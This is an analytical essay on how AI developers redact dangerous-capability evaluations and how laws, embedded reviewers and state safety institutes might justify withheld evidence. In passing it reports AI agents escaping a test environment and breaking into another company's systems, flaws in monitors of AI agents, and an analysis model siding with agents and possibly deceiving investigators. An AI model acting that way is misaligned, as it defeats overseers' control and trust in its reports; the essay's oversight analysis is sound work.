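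Some omissions changed how the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model did better than the experts on three tests and plausibly as well on the other three. On one of these, a virology test, the experts had answered a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison. Even so, without the expert scores, readers could tell only that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, not whether any of them was capable enough to be dangerous.

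The scoring method can also hide a change. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the same virology test in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so readers at the time had little reason to suspect that the format mattered.

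All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of how the testers drew out the models' abilities, and no concrete statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion. Fear of helping attackers might explain the first two gaps, though a developer can redact a sample question and let a third party vouch for the rest. It is a poor explanation for the third, because a statement such as "We would have reached the opposite conclusion if more than half the novices had succeeded" would not help an attacker.

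The same gap was the main complaint in Stein-Perlman (2025), *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published earlier that year. Readers could see the companies' evidence and conclusions, but not how the evidence supported the conclusions. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported that o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and came close to the maximum score on the fourth, but didn't explain why it thought the model was still below that level of capability. Anthropic had set numerical thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't say what passing one meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

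Stein-Perlman also argues that developers underestimate their models' abilities by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. He describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they don't support his broader conclusion that reported abilities are generally much too low. But they show that a score means little unless the developer says how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use.

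A developer can also make its reports hard to judge by adopting a vague safety policy before it runs any tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The ratings also cover only what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what the companies do.

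Their findings on thresholds matter most for a redacted summary. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most companies also used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" when describing major steps such as a pause in development. If a policy says only that the developer will act on "severe" risk, even a summary with perfect statistics can't show whether the developer followed it.

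### One threshold reached and the next one not

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic concludes that the model reaches one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, so it makes both a claim of danger and a claim of safety about the same subject. It had reached the same conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1 a few weeks earlier. According to the *System Card* (2026) for that model, Anthropic released it in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

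A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised experts the team would otherwise need. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by an outside group, uses only public evidence to examine Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The review is a fair indication of how well a reader of such a card can assess a claim like this.

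The reviewers agreed that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, and they could identify weak points in the argument. Most of it depended on experts' opinion that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, human participants had up to two or three hours, while the model had a graphics processor, one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and up to two hours of tool use. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and suspected that the model would have scored higher with more.

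Others can also check that estimate because the reviewers gave their figures. They priced a million tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so two to three hours of work would cost $300 to $750, or six to 15 times as much as the tokens, before counting the graphics processor. Cost may not be the right way to compare a person with a model, but readers can debate this because Anthropic published the limits it set.

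Outsiders can't check the experts' judgements. If an expert said that the model's plan for a weapon would fail, nobody outside can read the plan and disagree, and publishing it would be reckless if the expert were wrong. Outsiders also can't tell whether more skilful prompting would have produced a better plan. The safety claim depends mainly on these two points. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks.

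An outsider can check the wording of the threshold, which may have changed. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic used to define CB-2 by how much a model could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer definition requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas has only medium confidence in its analysis, and says Anthropic calls the change a clarification. If the account is accurate, a model that greatly helps a moderately resourced team could meet the old definition but not the new one. A summary should therefore quote the current threshold, say when it last changed, and state whether the model would have met the previous version.

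Comparisons with earlier models need similar care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, begins its safety evaluations section by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This helps only readers who know how dangerous Fable 5 is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks acceptable beside the last one while capabilities keep rising.

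Someone reading the Opus 5.5 card can ask the same questions about whether the evidence addresses the threshold as written, how many experts judged the model and in what fields, how the model's resources compared with the experts', and whether Anthropic says what would have changed its conclusion, but she can't check whether the experts were right. That matters most for the claim that the model falls short of the higher threshold, because if that claim were wrong, people would be exposed to a danger that Anthropic had told them was absent.

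### What the law lets a developer remove

Legislators have begun to regulate these redactions. The table compares California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

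| | Grounds for removing material | Duty to explain the removal | The full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for it allows | Keep for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Public safety, trade secrets, employees' or customers' privacy, information that other laws protect or control | None | Keep while the model is in use and for five years afterwards; give state officials access on request |
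| EU Code of Practice | Keeping safety and security measures effective; sensitive commercial information | None | Give the model report to the EU's AI Office; keep records for at least ten years |

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring what a public justification needs. A developer that removes the virology task from a report has to say roughly what it removed and why, so readers can tell whether the task was withheld as a hazard or as a trade secret. But this duty applies only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and a developer could interpret that limit broadly. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. "Significant uplift" would be true of the virology trial, though, and a court probably wouldn't call it misleading merely for being uninformative.

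The European and New York texts are less useful to readers and more useful to officials. Signatories of the EU Code publish a summary of their model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but the AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The New York bill's redaction rule applied to the developer's safety protocol. The bill also required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to replicate them, which would prevent a company from discarding the evidence behind an awkward result. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments remodelled it largely on California's law, so developers in New York should work from the amended text.

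None of the three requires the developer to say whether the missing material affects its conclusion. A developer's duty to follow its own published policy is also hard to enforce when the policy is vague. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

### How much a detainee must be told

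These rules list what a developer may remove but set no minimum for what must remain. Courts have had to set such a minimum for people whom governments accuse on secret evidence. The leading European case is *A v United Kingdom*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2009.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. They could appeal to a special tribunal, which considered both open evidence and closed evidence that the detainee could not see. A lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, saw the closed evidence and argued on the detainee's behalf. After seeing the closed evidence, the advocate needed the tribunal's permission to communicate with the detainee.

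The court accepted that a state may keep some evidence secret, and thought that special advocates could help make up for the secrecy. But it held that an advocate could do little of use unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively. If the government alleged that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he could offer an alibi or another reason for being there, even if he never saw the evidence. If the open material consisted only of general assertions, and the tribunal relied solely or to a decisive degree on the closed material, the hearing was unfair. The court found a violation on this ground for four of the men. The open material against two of them consisted largely of assertions that they belonged to extremist groups linked to al-Qaeda.

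"Significant uplift" resembles those general assertions. It gives the virologist nothing to rebut, and if she could speak to someone who had seen the file, she wouldn't know what to ask. With the third summary and its supplement, she could suggest checking whether the novices without the model had been able to use a particular public database, or whether both graders knew the technique in question. A developer can therefore test its summary by asking whether a competent outsider who read it could tell a reviewer what to look for.

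The analogy is weaker in other respects. A detainee knows where he was on a given day, perhaps better than the government does, but the virologist knows nothing about the trial that the developer doesn't. She can contribute expertise instead, so the summary has to be specific about methods more than events. The tribunal was also separate from the government and saw all the evidence, whereas the developer judges its own case. The law gave the detainee a right to challenge his detention because he had lost his liberty, and a refused question about viruses is a much smaller loss. A court can also disclose an allegation to just one man and his lawyers, while a developer that publishes a summary discloses it to attackers as well.

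The cases differ most in what should happen if the minimum can't be met. A government that can't disclose enough to justify holding someone has to release him or find another lawful basis. A developer that can't disclose enough to justify releasing a model could likewise withhold it, so the rule works fairly well for claims of safety. But the same rule would require the developer to lift the virology block and restore dangerous help because it couldn't safely describe the danger, which would put the virologist's neighbour at risk.

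The court's reasoning fits best when a developer accuses a particular person. The researchers whom Anthropic suspected of hiding ties to a banned country's government or military were in much the same position as the detainees, though with far less at stake. If the company privately told each researcher which employer or location it suspected, he could respond with a contract or a payslip. The company would not have to publish anything or reveal why it suspected him.

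## Giving independent reviewers the withheld evidence

The fullest summary of the virology trial ends with a statement that readers can't check whether the task resembles a real obstacle. An independent reviewer could read the task and tell them. The virologist would then have testimony about the evidence, but not the evidence itself. How useful that testimony is to her depends largely on terms that the developer and the reviewer settle before the review begins: who picks the reviewer, how much the reviewer sees, who controls the text of the report, and what happens if the reviewer finds something bad.

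### More than a verdict

A reviewer who says only that she agrees with the developer gives people one more opinion to take on trust. She helps them more if she says which parts of the developer's argument are weak. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. In METR's second review of that report (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They also thought several steps in the argument were weak without more analysis and experiments, and said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Readers would not have known that some of the reviewers' confidence came from a public record anyone can weigh if the reviewers had said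 only that they agreed.

A reviewer can also point to a weakness that outsiders can judge without secret information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic based its view of how well the model could automate research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, and any reader can question how much such a survey can show.

Two of METR's practices make its testimony easier to use. In an earlier review of Anthropic's evidence, METR (2025) listed the non-public material it had received (internal documents, written answers and interviews) and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on it. When Anthropic planned to revise its report on automated research, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how they differed. This let readers see how the reviewers' opinion had changed, which a single polished review would have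 hidden.

### Who picks the reviewer

At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Outside review ends self-grading, but the developer usually still chooses the reviewer. Experts worry about evaluators' independence for this reason, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

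Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially. That rule still allowed Anthropic to choose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A firm of Accenture's size probably doesn't depend on one partner, but it would still lose business if the partnership soured. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

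METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for such assessments. But a developer can still reward a reviewer by inviting it back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they rely on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. It suggests rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job with a company they assessed or its competitors, and requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest. Rotation is hard at present because few organisations can do this work, and each new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

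A developer that chooses when to hold a review can also wait until it expects a good result. This misleads readers in the same way as running four trials and reporting one, and even a careful reader of the report cannot detect it.

One compromise is to follow nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency selects inspectors but a state must consent to each one, partly to protect industrial secrets. In the invented case, a professional society of virologists could nominate reviewers, and the developer could reject a nominee on security grounds if it told the society why.

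### How much the reviewer sees

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for reviewers.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the reviewer sends requests and reads the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
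| AL2 | Grey-box: she also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: she can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

The last entry covers most cases in which secret evidence is a problem, because in those cases the developer has made its decision depend on a test. Under this scheme, the reviewer of a decisive test should usually have the deepest access.

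Reviewers need time as well as access. They have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days, and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more access and time, reviewers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or mistake a lucky answer for one.

The reviewer needs different evidence to answer the virologist and her neighbour. To check the virologist's concern, the claim that the model gives novices significant uplift, the reviewer needs the trial's file, with the task, the scoring key and the novices' plans. She could then regrade every plan without using the model. To tell the neighbour whether the block works, the reviewer needs the model with its safeguards on, plenty of time, and details of how the safeguards operate. A reviewer who has white-box access but not the file can't judge whether the trial was any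 good.

Embedded assessment goes further than AL3. The reviewer works inside the company with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents, so she can compare the company's policies with what people do. She can also read secrets that the company would never send over the internet, because she uses a company laptop in a company office. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

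### What happened in the first two embedded reviews

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside the company. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company fixed one of them within a day. METR thought that at least one flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that on-site access can reveal what outside testing would miss. But this was a single exercise in which one person examined part of one safeguard, and METR's published account doesn't mention testing whether staff responded properly when the monitors raised an alarm.

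The second review came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings on how the agents behaved and why.

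OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could investigate, and both sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had proposed in July for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Someone trying to find out whether OpenAI's next model is safe would probably ask those questions first.

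Within these limits, the investigators saw a great deal. They read agents' unredacted reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved or take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after earlier drafts were found to rely on incomplete data. Each return visit changed the report substantially.

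METR's (2026) full report describes how the investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each message's author in the transcripts OpenAI had provided. From this they estimated that the agents in those transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A reviewer of the virology trial could run a similar check by picking names from the list of recruits and asking for each person's plan. If a plan was missing, she could ask what had happened to that participant.

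The investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were enormous, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credits from the company. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and taking the agents' side too readily, and they say they could not rule out that it had deceived them. They deserve credit for admitting this, but the independent review still depended partly on a model that was made by the company under review and was itself under investigation.

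### Who controls the text

A developer can influence a report by approving its conclusions or by removing its evidence. For most of 2026, the argument was about approval. Reuters cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

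Control of the evidence can matter just as much. At OpenAI, the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work, but the company could remove any other non-public information. They stated that, except where the text said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong still called the terms extremely restrictive. He wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. He had a point about the terms, although OpenAI seems to have made little use of its power to remove information.

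Anthropic used a similar right heavily. In November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, concluding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

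Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more damaging. A competent witness can report unambiguous evidence with little loss, but outsiders need to see ambiguous evidence for themselves because they might weigh it differently from the experts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, defended them as protecting details that were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but the public can't judge how much Anthropic removed for each unless the company labels each redaction with its reason.

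Readers are even worse off when a report doesn't mark what it leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies and included findings from the three weeks at Anthropic. None of the companies had a right to approve the report, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, METR acknowledged that the published text lacks some supporting context and doesn't mark each omission. When an argument in the report looks thin, readers can't tell whether METR had little evidence or had more that it couldn't print. METR warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

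Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, that they never redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and that evaluators say whether each redaction affects their conclusions. This is sensible, but under most current terms the developer decides whether a redaction is narrow enough.

### Four levels of disclosure and the exit clause

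Even a reviewer with full access helps the public only as far as she can publish. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What people learn | What the virologist could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Nothing |
| A statement that a review took place | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Ask what the reviewer found |
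| A summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | Learn whether the reviewer thought the task realistic |
| A detailed report | The methods, specific findings, evidence and reasoning as well | Look for mistakes in the reviewer's reasoning |

The second level can do harm, because a developer that announces "independent experts reviewed our virology trial" invites people to assume that the experts approved of it. Only the fourth level gives a trained reader much to criticise, and the OpenAI investigation shows that it is feasible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood's analysis is 91 pages long.

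Some agreements could also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication after seeing the findings. In the version Charnock and colleagues describe, people would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. They acknowledge that a nervous developer may agree to a review only with such a clause, but they recommend guarantees that developers can't block findings.

An exit clause lets a developer hide unfavourable reports, and it also gives readers less reason to trust favourable ones. If a reviewer honestly finds that the virology block works, her finding is no less true because the developer could have suppressed the opposite one. But a reviewer who knows that a harsh draft may never appear has a reason to soften it, and the developer can threaten to block the report to bargain over particular sentences. A developer can also commission several reviews and allow only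 the most favourable one to be published. Readers also can't see how often a reviewer finds fault. If they have never read a critical report from her, they can't tell whether she works only with careful companies or never criticises anyone.

Publishing the purpose and dates helps with the last two problems. If a developer announces three reviews of its virology block and publishes only one, readers will draw their own conclusions about the other two. A developer that insists on an exit clause could also promise never to cite a blocked review in its favour, and to let the reviewer confirm that the developer used the clause.

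### When the reviewer finds something bad

If a reviewer discovers that the virology block barely works, publishing the finding may be too slow. It may also be unsafe, because attackers would read the report too. She therefore needs to be able to tell someone who can act. Charnock and colleagues suggest she go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. METR mentions no such procedure in its account of its first review at Anthropic. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings anyway, but a public justification can't rest on the hope that it always will.

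Companies have reasons to fear a written record of their failures. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on what had gone wrong. A developer might therefore decide not to invite reviewers. As long as reviews are voluntary, a careless company can avoid this risk by never holding one. Charnock and colleagues want agreements that protect evaluators from lawsuits over good-faith work and preserve their rights as whistleblowers.

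Employees also need protection, because much of what a reviewer learns comes from them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and that fear would limit what reviewers can learn, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

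### What became of the September promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access too. Both companies have since taken steps to keep their promises, but Anthropic has come closer to doing so.

On 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun to give a METR team this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports. It may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.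 The heavily redacted November report came from a separate project that began earlier, so it doesn't show how well the new terms work. The new terms should make redactions on that scale harder to defend if the companies keep to them.

METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Evaluators on a middle tier receive less access but can publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A virologist who wanted an independent assessment of a biological safeguard would therefore probably be relying on a reviewer that Anthropic could stop from publishing, although METR's team may look at biology as well.

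On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learned by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

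In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because assessors get access to only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. He seems to be right, based on the published terms. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access.

### What the law adds

All of these reviews were voluntary, but Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers (companies that build the most advanced models) to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. A developer must also describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

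When audits are required every year, a developer can't invite auditors only when it expects good news. But the developer still hires the auditor, and the audit concerns compliance. If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards against biological misuse in its framework, an auditor may truthfully confirm that it kept the promise without asking whether the virology trial was sound. Stelling and colleagues found many similarly vague promises in companies' safety policies.

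The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to giving reviewers the withheld evidence. It requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations and to give them "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't define appropriate access, which is largely why Charnock and colleagues wrote their January paper.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register in which AI auditors would have to enrol, and a way for people to report misconduct by them. The virologist could look up a reviewer in the register, and reviewers would have more reason to be honest. But she would learn little from it about how well the reviewer could judge virology trials, and nothing about what was in the file.

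### Whom the reviewer speaks for

Suppose the developer does all of this well. Its reviewer is competent, unpaid and free to publish, and she reports that the virology trial justifies the block. The virologist may still object that the reviewer was never likely to say anything else. Most people who make a career of testing AI for catastrophic risks believe the risks are serious, and so do many people at the companies that invite them. One of the three investigators at OpenAI wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. That was a personal opinion, and the investigator may well have formed it by studying the evidence. But a citizen who thinks AI companies exaggerate the danger will not feel that this investigator was asking questions on her behalf.

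Adding reviewers won't help much if they all come from the same small field. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies have listed it for the next round.

A shared outlook does less harm when the developer claims that a model is safe. If a reviewer expects to find danger, looks hard and finds none, the neighbour has good reason to believe the claim. Her agreement is much weaker evidence for a claim of danger, because she may have needed less convincing than the virologist does. A good rule is therefore to include a reviewer whose previous views lean against the claim. METR's November report is somewhat more convincing because, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research substantially.

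For the virology trial, the developer could invite a virologist who has publicly argued that such trials exaggerate the risk. It should vet her competence and ability to keep a secret, but not her opinions. It could also assign another reviewer to argue the other side, whatever her own view, much as a special advocate does for a detainee. Before opening the file, this reviewer could collect questions from people who have read the redacted summary.

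Both ideas have drawbacks. A committed sceptic may refuse to be persuaded by anything, and a developer could pick a weak one for show. An assigned opponent may argue without conviction. Outsiders can partly guard against this if each reviewer signs her own opinion and the developer publishes the disagreements. After such a review of the invented trial, they might read something like this:

> We read the task, the scoring key and all 60 plans, and regraded the plans without knowing who had used the model. We would have failed one of the 12 novices who passed with the model, and otherwise agreed with the developer's graders. Two of us think the task resembles a real obstacle. The third, whose job was to argue against the block, thinks a real attacker would find the task trivial. She would not have imposed the block, but she found no serious error in the developer's reasoning. The developer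 removed one paragraph, which described the task. We did not test whether the block works.

The virologist can use this to recalculate the gain. If one pass was a mistake, 11 of 30 novices succeeded with the model, and the gain falls to 23 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 2 to 44. She also knows exactly where the experts disagree, and can tell her neighbour that nobody has yet checked the block.

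The third reviewer's verdict is the most valuable part for public justification, because under the accessibility requirement the developer's reasoning must be competent, even if others disagree with it. A sceptic who would have decided otherwise but found no serious error has judged the developer's competence on the virologist's behalf. This judgement by proxy works only for people who would accept the sceptic as their proxy. The neighbour, who worries that the block is too weak, would want a different reviewer.

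## Relying on government safety institutes

The virologist and her neighbour may never agree on a private reviewer, but if they live in the same democracy, they share a government. Both might accept a state institute's verdict on the virology trial because its staff answer to a minister, the minister answers to a legislature, and voters can remove the legislators. Private reviewers aren't accountable to voters in this way. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews some of the company's decisions about users' posts. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public debate.

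A state body can also hold classified material, which may help it judge whether the novices' task resembles a real obstacle. That depends partly on what actual attackers are trying to do, and perhaps only intelligence agencies know this. If the law allows, a state body can demand the records of every trial the developer has run, including any the developer would rather not disclose.

These advantages have drawbacks. Ministers who answer to voters also have policies to defend, and an institute can't publish classified material, even if it would help readers. Most safety institutes also have no legal power to demand anything.

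### How the institutes get access and what they publish

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

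The institute had already had trouble getting access to models that autumn. In September, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the institute said no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at its release. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When a reporter asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

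An institute that depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*) has a reason not to embarrass a company whose next model it wants to see. Britain also has a commercial interest, since the MPs' committee hopes the country can make money exporting AI testing and assurance. That could encourage rigour, because customers won't pay for worthless assurance, but it could also encourage friendliness towards the companies that supply the models.

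Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later, the MPs' committee still listed the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework.

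The AI Security Institute publishes a good deal, but not everything it knows and not always promptly. It has studied more than 30 advanced systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses representative subsets of its test tasks instead of the full set. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the length of computer-security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, faster than its November estimate of eight months. It published the new figure in May. Officials could have acted during those three months on a trend that citizens couldn't see, though the delay was short and the institute may have used it to check the estimate.

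The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has become much more secretive. In May, its parent agency, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This gives it better access than many private reviewers get. But the centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, so a politician was helping to set the terms of its testing.

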